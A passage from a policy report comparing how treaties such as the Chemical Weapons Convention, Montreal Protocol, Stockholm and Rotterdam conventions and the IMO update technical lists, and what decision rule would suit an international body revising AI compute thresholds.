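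The assumption that members don't know which side of future decisions they will be on has also become unrealistic. It was reasonable in 1996, when the members were meant to be partners and could not predict which technologies would matter. Since 2022, Russia has been able to expect many new controls to work against it. It has little future cooperation to lose by objecting, and the model does not cover a member that is on the losing side nearly every time.

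The model therefore explains the choice of consensus in 1996 better than it explains the results of consensus today. A vote would have put the blocked items on the common list and given countries such as India and Türkiye at least a political commitment to control them, though it would not have forced Russia to control anything.

### A body that can enforce its decisions

If an outside authority can make members comply, a majority rule is nearly always best in the model. In the example with 42 countries, the best threshold would be 28 votes, however much governments valued the future. Unanimity would be best only if even the supporters gained almost nothing. For instance, if taking part reduced their payoff by 0.98 instead of 0.5, the formula would require 98% of members to agree, which in practice means all 42.

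An international body for AI might be able to enforce its thresholds if it could cut off chips or market access to countries that ignored them. That would remove one good reason for a veto, but it would also make being outvoted worse, because a losing country could no longer ignore the result. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, enforcement raises the external costs of every rule short of unanimity. Countries that expected to be outvoted often might refuse to join, and the body could not enforce anything against them.

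Powerful countries are a particular difficulty because they have less to lose if cooperation ends. Maggi and Morelli did not fully work out this case, but they expected that the best rule might give a veto only to the strongest members. For AI chips, the United States would be an obvious candidate for such a veto.

The EU is a partial exception to the model's prediction. Its dual-use list is binding law, and it can take a member state to court for ignoring the list. But because of the condition in Article 17(1), the Commission waited for all 27 governments before adding the blocked items.

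A body could keep a veto for new entries and use majority voting to adjust existing numbers, as some treaties do for technical annexes. The increase from 29 to 70 WT would have suited majority voting, since it changed little for any government. But the choice between 4,800 and 6,000 for an AI chip's total processing performance decides whether Nvidia's A100 needs a licence, even though it looks just as technical.

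## How do other international bodies update technical lists?

Several treaties allow their members to update technical rules by vote if they fail to reach consensus. These include the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals and the pollution rules of the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The Rotterdam Convention has much the same members as the Stockholm Convention, but one member's objection keeps a chemical off its list. A few governments have used this power to block the listing of white asbestos since 2006.

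The bodies that can vote seldom do, but the possibility of a vote still seems to help when a change clearly has enough votes to pass. It has not helped the IMO, whose members have twice put off a decision on greenhouse gases.

### Adjusting the limits on ozone-damaging chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits how much of certain chemicals each country may produce and consume. Its parties can use an "adjustment", which binds all of them, to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. To add a chemical, they have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the governments that ratify it.

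Under Article 2.9, as published by Japan's economy ministry, METI, the parties must first make every effort to reach consensus on adjustments. If that fails, they can adopt them by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The secretariat must circulate proposals at least six months before the meeting.

At first, the countries in favour also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave large consumers such as the United States extra weight. The London Amendment of 1990 (available from the UN Environment Programme) replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest.

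Suppose 180 parties vote, and 130 of them are developing countries. Two thirds is 120 votes, so under a simple two-thirds rule the developing countries could pass an adjustment by themselves. Under the double majority rule, they also need 26 of the 50 developed countries. Either group can block a change if half of its members vote against it, but no single country can.

Many adjustments only change a number. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records one from 1995 that lowered the limit on HCFCs, which industry had adopted as less harmful substitutes for CFCs. A developed country's yearly limit had been its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1% of its 1989 CFC consumption, and the adjustment replaced "three point one" with "two point eight". For a country that had used 2,000 tonnes of HCFCs and 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1989, weighted by the damage they do to ozone,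 the limit fell from 5,100 to 4,800 tonnes.

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists rounds of adjustments from 1990 onwards. The parties appear to have agreed on all of them by consensus, without needing to vote.

One of the harder negotiations took place in 2007, when the parties brought forward the end of HCFC use in developing countries from 2040 to 2030. China, a large producer, worried about the cost. The parties reached consensus after richer countries promised developing countries enough money, through the protocol's fund, to pay for the change. Industry also had substitutes for most uses, which would have made agreement easier under any voting rule.

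### How Novichok agents got onto the chemical weapons list

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, including Russia, and bans chemical weapons altogether. Its annex sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 has the strictest controls and covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to the schedules goes through these steps:

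1. A member proposes the change, and the convention's executive council, which has 41 members, examines it.
2. Within 90 days, the council recommends that the members accept or reject it.
3. If the council recommends acceptance, the change passes unless a member objects within another 90 days.
4. If a member objects, the annual conference of all members decides. It first seeks consensus. If it can't reach one, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours of further talks, and then a two-thirds majority is enough.

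No member can opt out of a change, which normally takes effect 180 days after the official notice of approval. The third step resembles the silence procedure that the Wassenaar states used in 2004, except that an objection here only moves the decision to a body that can vote.

The members first used this procedure to change the schedules after the attack on the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The attackers used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union had developed and that the schedules did not cover. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals to Schedule 1, as OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records. (The OPCW is the organisation in The Hague that runs the convention.)

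Russia objected to the proposal and put forward additions of its own. According to an Associated Press story carried in Fox News' *Nerve agent Novichok*, Russia relented after making its counterproposal. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, according to OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). The process took a little over 13 months. The new entries took effect in June 2020 and bind all members, including Russia.

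Russia had good reason to expect defeat in a vote. In June 2018 the members had decided, over Russian opposition, to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The vote was 82 to 24, or 77% in favor, well above two thirds. By settling, Russia got chemicals it had proposed onto the list and avoided a public defeat over a weapon that many governments associated with it. This is an inference from the 2018 vote, and Russia might have accepted the same exchange under a pure consensus rule.

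The members do not always resolve their disagreements. The decision of June 2018 came at a "political cost", according to CBW Events, an independent project that reports on the meetings. The disagreement spread to the OPCW's budget, which included money for the new investigations, and the members could no longer adopt it by consensus. They voted on the budget again in 2019, one day after agreeing on the Novichok entries (CBW Events, *CW destruction, attribution, a vote on the budget and EC membership*, 2019).

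The power to vote did not keep the list current either. The convention took effect in 1997, and the first addition came 22 years later, prompted by an attempted murder. In 2020 the OPCW found that the nerve agent used on the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny resembled the newly listed families but did not belong to any entry. Unlike an export control list, the convention's list is backed by a general ban on using any toxic chemical, listed or not, as a weapon, so the gap affected declarations and inspections more than the ban itself.

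### Two chemical treaties with different rules

The Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions come closest to a controlled comparison. Both keep lists of hazardous chemicals, and both have a committee of scientists that recommends additions. Their members meet together every two years, often represented by the same delegates. Stockholm has 186 parties and Rotterdam has 167.

| | Stockholm Convention | Rotterdam Convention |
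|---|---|---|
| Effect of listing a chemical | Parties end or restrict production and use, with exemptions | Importing countries decide whether to admit it, and exporters must respect their decisions |
| Votes needed if consensus fails | Three quarters of those voting | No vote possible |
| Can a party opt out? | Yes | No |
| Chemicals listed in 2025 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 |

The results in the last row, from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), suggest that the Rotterdam list is harder to extend, although it might be expected to be easier because it bans nothing. As with a Wassenaar entry, each government still decides for itself which trade in a listed item to allow.

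The raw count exaggerates the difference because chemicals that fail to be listed stay on Rotterdam's agenda. Six of the ten had already failed in 2023. But none of the four new chemicals was listed, and the two chemicals that were listed, the pesticides carbosulfan and fenthion, had waited about ten years.

The pesticide chlorpyrifos was on both agendas. On 4 May 2025 the Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate it, with exemptions for uses such as controlling locusts and protecting building foundations from termites. Four days later, the Rotterdam parties failed to agree even to share information about it when it crosses a border. Russia objected, arguing that chlorpyrifos did not meet the criteria for listing.

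The voting rule is only one possible reason for this. A Stockholm party that dislikes a listing can negotiate an exemption for the uses it cares about or opt out altogether, but Rotterdam offers neither option. According to the text of the Rotterdam Convention, the 2025 decision on carbosulfan took effect "for all Parties" on 22 October that year. A government that does not want a Rotterdam listing to apply to its own trade therefore has to block it for everyone.

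Governments also fear that a Rotterdam listing has effects beyond what the treaty requires. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats listed pesticides as highly hazardous, and Argentina complains that private certification bodies treat the list as a ban and shut its farmers out of markets. Observers at the 2025 conference doubted Argentina's claim, because the main certifiers had restricted many of the chemicals before any listing. Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes the remaining deadlocks almost entirely to countries that produce the chemicals, but an EU note on the Austrian Parliament's website instead mentions objections from countries that use the pesticides in farming.

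### India's defeat in 2015

The Stockholm parties first voted on a listing in May 2015, according to the Council of the EU (2015). The chemical was pentachlorophenol, a pesticide and wood preservative. India had blocked consensus by disputing the findings of the scientific committee, on which it had a seat, and Switzerland called for a vote.

Reports of the result differ slightly. The Guardian Nigeria's *Toxic pesticide globally banned after UN negotiations* gives 94 votes in favour, while EnviroNews Nigeria's *Triple Cops* gives 90, with two against and eight abstentions. Either way, supporters had far more than three quarters of the vote. They also kept an exemption for treating utility poles and their cross-arms, according to PAN International's *Decisions taken at the 2015 Conference of the Parties*.

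India lost the vote on pentachlorophenol but did not have to apply the result. Parties to the Stockholm Convention have a year to opt out of a new listing, and India went further when it joined, declaring that no new listing would bind it until it ratified that listing. In 2020 it ratified seven of the later additions, but not pentachlorophenol. The ban therefore took effect without India, which left a gap in the treaty's coverage.

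The parties approved all six additions of 2023 and 2025 without a vote of this kind, granting exemptions to reach agreement. At the 2025 conference the working group on new listings met for more than 30 hours, and some of the exemptions it negotiated, including one for paint on ammunition, can last until 2041. Delegates complained that governments were asking for exemptions the scientific committee had considered unnecessary.

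The Stockholm parties also had to correct a mistake. In 2023 they listed UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight, after the airline industry had assured the committee that it was switching to alternatives. UV-328 was then found in sealing tape and adhesives in nearly 4,000 aircraft due for delivery to more than 60 countries, at eight or nine grams per aircraft. Several parties opted out of the listing. The rest agreed in May 2025 to add an exemption for aircraft until 2030, and urged one another not to do this routinely. The correction took two years, half as long as Wassenaar took to fix its entry on intrusion software, and countries that could not wait could legally opt out in the meantime.

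### Nearly twenty years of blocking white asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer, and builders still use it in cement and roofing in many countries. Rotterdam's scientific committee recommended it for the list, and the parties agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria. They have failed to list it ever since, although the objectors have changed:

| Conference | Parties reported as objecting |
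|---|---|
| 2011 | Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Vietnam |
| A later conference | Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India, Syria |
| 2023 | Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India, Pakistan |
| 2025 | Six parties |

The names for 2011 come from Insurance Journal (2011), those in the second row from Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*, and those for 2023 from *UN Convention Defiled* by the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen. Only Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan appear in all three. Canada, once a major exporter, stopped mining asbestos and later banned it, but its change of position did not affect the outcome because other countries still objected.

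Some objectors want to end the discussion. In 2023 Russia proposed taking chrysotile off the list of candidates, the European Commission reported. In 2025 Kazakhstan suggested dropping any item that three conferences in a row had failed to settle, which would have made a temporary veto permanent. It withdrew the idea after a debate.

### The attempt to change Rotterdam's rule

The Rotterdam Convention requires consensus to add a chemical to its main list, but its parties can amend the treaty itself by a three-quarters vote, an option the Wassenaar Arrangement lacks. In 2023 Switzerland and other governments tried to use the amendment vote to get around the consensus requirement.

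One proposal would have created a new list, Annex VIII, for chemicals that the scientific committee had recommended but the conference had failed to list. Parties could have added a chemical to it by a three-quarters vote, and the annex would have bound only the countries that ratified the change. As with the EU's 500 series, willing countries would have applied the blocked entries among themselves, but they would have done so within the treaty.

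Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) describes what happened on the last day, 12 May 2023. Nigeria called for a vote. China argued that the new annex was really a change to the main list and so needed consensus. Russia and Saudi Arabia argued that the sponsors had revised their text too late. Russia twice appealed against the president's decision to go ahead, and each appeal required its own secret ballot:

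| Ballot | Parties voting | In favour | Share | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First appeal (support for the president) | 141 | 90 | 64% | Half |
| Second appeal (support for the president) | 141 | 95 | 67% | Half |
| New annex | 132 | 92 | 70% | Three quarters |

The sponsors needed 99 votes and fell seven short. The two appeals took several hours, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* (2023) recounts, and nine fewer parties voted at the end. Fatigue probably did not change the result, because the sponsors would still have lost if all 95 supporters from the second ballot had voted for the annex.

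India said afterwards that the 40 countries on the other side represented more than half of the world's population. Nobody can check this because the ballot was secret, but it is plausible, since China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil had all spoken against voting that day. Each country has one vote, so Tuvalu has as much weight as India, and a large country that loses has some reason to question the vote's legitimacy. Japan and Kenya also wanted to postpone the decision, so the resistance went well beyond asbestos exporters.

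The parties returned to the problem in 2025 and considered smaller measures. Brazil wanted a permanent committee on the treaty's effectiveness, which the EU opposed. They agreed on more training for the scientific committee, a translated handbook and further requests for information. None of these measures prevents a government that accepts the science from blocking a listing anyway. Both conventions' rules of procedure also still have the general voting clause in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. The Stockholm parties, too, therefore need consensus on most other matters of substance.

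### Tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, maintains technical rules for ships, including MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Governments used to have to accept each amendment formally before it could take effect. Many neglected to, and amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 convention on safety at sea never came into force. The IMO's members therefore switched to tacit acceptance, which counts silence as consent.

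For a typical change to a MARPOL annex, the parties adopt the text, by a two-thirds vote if necessary, and set a deadline at least ten months away for governments to object. The amendment fails only if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up half of the world's shipping by tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline for every party except those that objected. Amendments therefore enter into force at least 16 months after adoption, as BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, notes. BIMCO values the fixed date because it lets shipping companies plan.

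Tacit and formal acceptance differ most when many governments do nothing. Suppose a treaty has 90 parties, of which 40 accept an amendment, 10 object and 40 never reply. Under tacit acceptance the amendment takes effect, because fewer than a third of the parties objected. If two thirds had to accept it formally, it would fail, because it would need 60 acceptances. A government that opts out gains little, since other countries can apply the rule to its ships when they enter port.

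According to BIMCO, the parties adopt such adjustments at most meetings without much dispute. The Net-Zero Framework met more opposition. It would set yearly limits on the greenhouse gases from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed them. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that 63 states backed the draft in April 2025. The United States then campaigned against it, and in October a special session met to adopt it.

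Opponents attacked the procedure as well as the text. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* explains that several delegations wanted the framework, or future changes to it, to need formal acceptance by two thirds of the parties, together holding at least half of the world's tonnage. Bureau Veritas, a ship inspection company, thought the dispute over tacit acceptance exposed the division between delegates. On the last day, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year and won by 57 votes to 49, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. China and India voted for the delay. Japan and South Korea, which had supported the draft in April, abstained.

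The framework's supporters regained some support at the next regular session, in spring 2026, but remained well below the two thirds they needed. DatamarNews' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain* counts 55 countries that spoke for the framework and 51 that spoke for weakening or reopening it, which puts supporters at 52% of those that took a side. The official summary, IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026), refers to rebuilding trust.

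World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that the members put off the decision again on 4 December 2026. They approved the outline of a weaker text rather than reopen the special session. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes this text, which drops the framework's two levels of targets, at least at first, and would let companies invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into a common fund. The rules would start in 2029 instead of 2027. Talks resume in April.

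The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision could make it harder to agree afterwards on the guidelines, checks and certificates that the rules need (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He may be right, but the supporters also had no sign of a two-thirds majority. Tuvalu, which had wanted a stronger measure from the start, has talked of going to the International Court of Justice.

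Russia's objections have frustrated American proposals in Vienna, but the United States has itself helped to stop a measure that most of the other members wanted in London.

### Does an unused vote help?

If the supporters of a change can win a vote, an objector can only delay the change. The objector does better to negotiate while the others still want unanimity, and may gain an exemption, money or a list entry of its own. A government with a veto can wait instead. The power to vote can therefore speed agreement even when no vote is held, provided everyone expects that a vote would succeed.

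Russia's change of position on Novichok fits this explanation, as do the Stockholm listings that have passed by consensus since India's defeat. At the IMO, supporters could vote but needed a two-thirds majority, and half of the members were opposed, so the opponents had little reason to settle.

The evidence is weaker than this pattern suggests. The Montreal Protocol's parties may have reached consensus more because of its fund and the supply of substitutes than because of Article 2.9. For chlorpyrifos, the Stockholm rules, unlike Rotterdam's, allowed a vote, an opt-out and exemptions, but one pesticide is not enough to show which of these persuaded the reluctant governments. The opt-out may have mattered most, because governments that could opt out had no reason to stop the others.

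Voting can also fail for practical reasons. At the end of the 2025 chemicals conferences, two parties blocked the Eastern European nominations for several committees. When other delegates challenged a president's ruling on the matter, Russia asked for a secret ballot and a check on whether enough parties were in the room. Too few were, so no vote could take place and the seats stayed empty.

### The rules side by side

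| Body | Votes needed to change the list or limit | Opt-out | Who has to comply | What holdouts have achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | None if nobody objects within 90 days; otherwise two thirds | No | Every member | Russia delayed the Novichok entries, then accepted them alongside its own |
| Montreal Protocol (chemicals already covered) | Two thirds, including majorities of developing and developed countries | No | Every party | Reluctant countries obtained funding |
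| Stockholm Convention | Three quarters | Yes | Parties that have not opted out | India lost the 2015 vote but stayed outside the listing |
| Rotterdam Convention | Consensus | No | Every party | A few parties have kept chrysotile off the list since 2006 |
| IMO (MARPOL annexes) | Two thirds to adopt; fails later if a third of the parties, or half of world tonnage, object | Yes | Parties that have not refused | Opponents delayed and weakened the Net-Zero Framework |
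| Wassenaar Arrangement | Consensus | No | Every participating state, but only politically | Russia has very likely blocked most of the disputed items since 2022 |

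## Which decision rule would suit a body that maintains AI definitions?

Governments have not yet asked any international body to maintain a binding definition of AI. The OECD's members maintain a common definition, but only as a recommendation. The European Commission can change a threshold in binding law, but only for the EU. In June 2026 the United States, acting on its own, restricted two AI models by name rather than by defining a category.

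### How governments update AI definitions now

The OECD, whose 38 members in 2023 were mostly rich democracies, adopted its definition of an AI system in May 2019 and revised it on 8 November 2023. The old text listed predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs. The new text adds "content", so it clearly includes programs that write text or draw pictures. It also covers systems whose objectives are only implicit. The versions are four and a half years apart, but the members probably did most of the work on the revision in the last year or so, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made generative AI a political issue.

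Under Article 6 of the OECD's founding convention, a recommendation needs the agreement of all members, each with one vote. A member with doubts can abstain, which lets the others adopt the text without it applying to the abstainer. Wassenaar states do not have this option.

The revision was also easy to accept because it was not binding and neither Russia nor China belongs to the OECD. But revising a recommendation does not update the national laws that copied its earlier version. The American statute behind the "superintelligence" order of September 2026 still closely follows the OECD's 2019 wording.

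The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 51, the Commission can change this number by delegated act, for example to allow for better algorithms. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population, so no single government can stop the change.

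*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites this power as an example of how regulators could revise thresholds quickly. The power covers the threshold but not the Act's definition of an "AI system", which the EU can change only by passing new legislation. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), President Biden's order on AI also left revisions of its threshold to the Secretary of Commerce, and a California bill that the governor vetoed would have left them to a state agency.

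### Two models restricted by letter

On 12 June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the AI company Anthropic a letter about its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm newsletter *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (Ha and Barnhill, 2026) quotes the letter as requiring a licence "to all destinations worldwide and to all 'foreign persons.'" This covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest, so it switched off both models for everyone.

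BIS cited both its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule on military intelligence users in ten countries, including China and Russia. It named two products and did not rely on the 10²⁶ threshold for model weights, which it had kept in its regulations but not enforced.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that other public models could do the same things without a workaround. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in reversing the decision, but it was right that the letter set no standard. Another developer could not have told from it whether access to its own model would be suspended next.

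The U.S. government reportedly let some approved companies and agencies use Mythos 5 from 26 June. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department had first reviewed the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

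The episode took 18 days, less time than most international bodies need to circulate a proposal. A government acting alone can correct its mistakes quickly. But customers in allied countries lost access immediately, and their governments had no formal way to object.

### What the proposed agreements say

Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit the computing power developers use to train AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. Scholefield and colleagues found that the proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000.

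The draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out its decision rules in detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards AI much smarter than humans. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Two organs would share the power to change these numbers:

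- The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.
- The Coalition Technical Body would propose changes to technical definitions. If waiting would create a security risk, its Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

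The draft does not make clear what happens to a routine change if one council member fails to respond. The veto clause suggests that the technical body's change would stand until a member vetoed it. If the council has to approve the change, as it does for emergency changes after 30 days, one member's silence would block it. Negotiators would need to settle this, since it is easier for a government to block a change by not responding than by openly vetoing it.

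Other countries could recommend amendments but would have no vote, although the council could add members. The United States and China would also have power over individual projects. A Brazilian laboratory planning a run of 10²³ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

The website of a 2025 book that makes the same case for a halt has a related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is meant only as an illustration. Its Article XIV lets the technical secretariat change definitions with a majority vote of the Executive Council. Majority voting differs from consensus only if a council has at least three members, because a majority of two is both of them.

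Other proposals focus on how often to review the threshold. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, proposes that the signatories meet at least once a year to discuss changes. Scholefield and colleagues cite other researchers who want a review every couple of months. The Wassenaar states also meet every year, but frequent meetings help only if the members can reach a decision at them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise the threshold, using tests of what models can do. If a new model matched the previous best with less computing power, the panel would lower the threshold. For example, if reaching a certain score took 10²⁴ operations last year and takes 4 × 10²³ now, the panel could multiply the threshold by 0.4. They admit such tests are still imprecise and want a large safety margin.

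Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, deals with the opposite decision, when to raise or end a limit. He recommends an agreement that lasts five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not then agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Because the agreement expires by default, a state that refused both the conditions and an extension could end the limit for everyone. Finke suggests that agreement among a named group of signatories might be enough if unanimity looks too unlikely.

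Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which a country could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI. The most important decision in this scheme would be whether to certify a country, since a refusal would cut it off from new chips. The rule for making that decision would matter at least as much as the rule for changing a threshold.

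*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) includes the Wassenaar Arrangement as one of five case studies of security agreements. It concludes that an AI agreement must be able to adapt quickly and needs technical experts inside its governing bodies, but it leaves open which decisions an AI institution should make and how. It also lists Russia's blocking of the control lists under "non-compliance". This is misleading because the consensus rule allows every participating state to object. A body that wanted to treat repeated blocking as a breach would have to write that into its rules.

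### Why a limit gets weaker if nobody changes it

A training limit is meant to restrict what AI models can do, but it restricts computing power because developers can measure that in advance. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed falls to a third every year. The table shows how far a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to keep pace.

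| Years after the limit is set | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² |

After four years, a developer could reach the original level by running 16 H100 chips at full speed for about nine days. In 2025, these chips cost about $500,000 in total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes from this kind of trend that preventing violations indefinitely is probably not viable, but that verification might provide time to prepare defences.

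The trend may not continue at this rate. The MIRI draft would also restrict research on better algorithms, which should slow progress. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design used in today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of the usual trend.

A threshold that only triggers reporting or testing may instead need to rise, as Belfield expects, so that it continues to apply to only a few of the largest models. A veto that keeps such a threshold too low creates unnecessary paperwork for developers of ordinary models, whereas one that keeps a ban's threshold too high lets developers legally train the models that the ban was meant to prevent.

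### One update under four rules

Suppose a body with 30 member states bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A year later its experts find that developers need only a third as many operations as before, and they propose lowering the limit to 3.3 × 10²³. Country D, a member with large data centres, objects because one of its companies is planning a run of 8 × 10²³ operations, which is currently legal but would be banned under the new limit.

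Under consensus, D can block the change by itself without leaving the agreement, breaking any rule or giving a reason, and its company can go ahead with the run. D can also offer to trade its consent for something else, such as an exemption. If nobody objected, the members could adopt the new limit at their next annual meeting. A difficult proposal can take three years at Wassenaar, and if D keeps objecting, the process can continue indefinitely.

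If two thirds of the members can adopt a proposal, D needs ten allies to block it. Suppose the body requires six months' notice of proposals, as the Montreal Protocol does, and gives governments another six months to prepare after the vote. The new limit then applies a year after it is proposed. If D loses the vote, it has to comply, cheat or leave.

How easily D can leave depends on the withdrawal clause. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, based on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a large data centre. Under that clause, D could lose the vote, give notice the next day and leave two months before the lower limit took effect. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, so the lower limit would bind D for at least six months. During its notice period, D would also have to give up its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. If D later worked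 towards superintelligence, the remaining members could use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

Under a majority rule with an opt-out, D cannot stop the others from lowering their own limits, but it can keep the old one. At the IMO, a typical change with this option takes at least 16 months from adoption to enter into force. If D opts out, its company can carry out its run legally, and foreign companies have a reason to bring their larger runs to D as well. For example, a run of 5 × 10²³ operations would be legal in D but illegal in the other 29 countries. One country's opt-out could therefore remove most of a training ban's effect, whereas a chemicals treaty would lose only that country's market.

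The body could also let its experts lower the limit unless members object within 90 days. The result depends on how many objections it takes:

- If one objection is enough, D can still block the change. It has to do so openly and before a deadline, but otherwise the rule works like consensus.
- If a third of the members must object, D needs nine allies.
- If a majority must object, D needs 15 allies. The EU's rule for its own threshold is closest to this version.

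The table compares the four rules. Its fourth column shows how much further efficiency would improve before the new limit applied, if the old trend continued.

| Rule | Who can stop the change | Time until it applies | Efficiency gain in that time | What D can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any member | One to three years, or never | 3 to 27 times, or more | Object and carry on |
| Two-thirds majority | 11 members | About 12 months | 3 times | Comply, cheat or leave |
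| Majority with opt-out | Half the members, but only for everyone else | About 16 months | 4.3 times | Keep the old limit legally |
| Experts, unless a third object | 10 members | About 3 months | 1.3 times | Find nine allies, or comply, cheat or leave |

Even under the two-thirds rule, the limit would be out of date on the day it took effect. The experts would do better to propose the value they expect to be right on that day, which in this example is 1.1 × 10²³ instead of 3.3 × 10²³. Members might be reluctant, though, to tighten a limit on the basis of a forecast.

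### Where the comparison with export controls breaks down

Wassenaar's experience is a good guide for only some AI definitions. If governments only want a common description of the chips that need an export licence, they can adopt it without the holdout, as they did with the blocked items. A common definition for reporting or statistics can also work without every country taking part.

A ban on dangerous training is harder, because it has to bind the countries most able to break it. The other Wassenaar states could control quantum computers without Russia because Russia was not a main supplier. But if the United States or China refused to accept a training limit, the agreement would leave out one of the two countries it most needed. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think even a pause by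 both countries would gain only a couple of years unless the two countries also enforced it elsewhere.

The cost of going ahead without a country therefore depends on its chips:

| Country outside the agreement | Can the members stop it from training large models? | Cost of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Has few AI chips and cannot make them | Probably, by refusing to sell it more | Low |
| Has large data centres but imports its chips | Only gradually, as its chips become outdated | High for several years |
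| Designs or makes advanced chips itself | Not by export controls alone | Very high |

The concentrated supply chain helps with the first two kinds of country. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips are handled by only one to three companies. A small coalition that included those companies' home governments could pressure most countries, though not to the same degree the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips.

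Export controls and training limits also put different burdens on the members. A Wassenaar entry restricts sales abroad, and each state can still approve every sale. A training limit restricts what a member's own companies do at home, which gives a government more reason to object. The most regular change to the Wassenaar list has been to raise the computer threshold, which pleased exporters. A training limit would need regular tightening, which would be less popular.

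A single blocked change would also do more damage to an AI agreement. The Wassenaar dual-use list has more than 1,000 items, and most of it worked normally while the proposals on quantum computers failed. An AI agreement might depend on one or two numbers, so a member that could block changes to them could weaken the whole agreement.

### The case for keeping a veto

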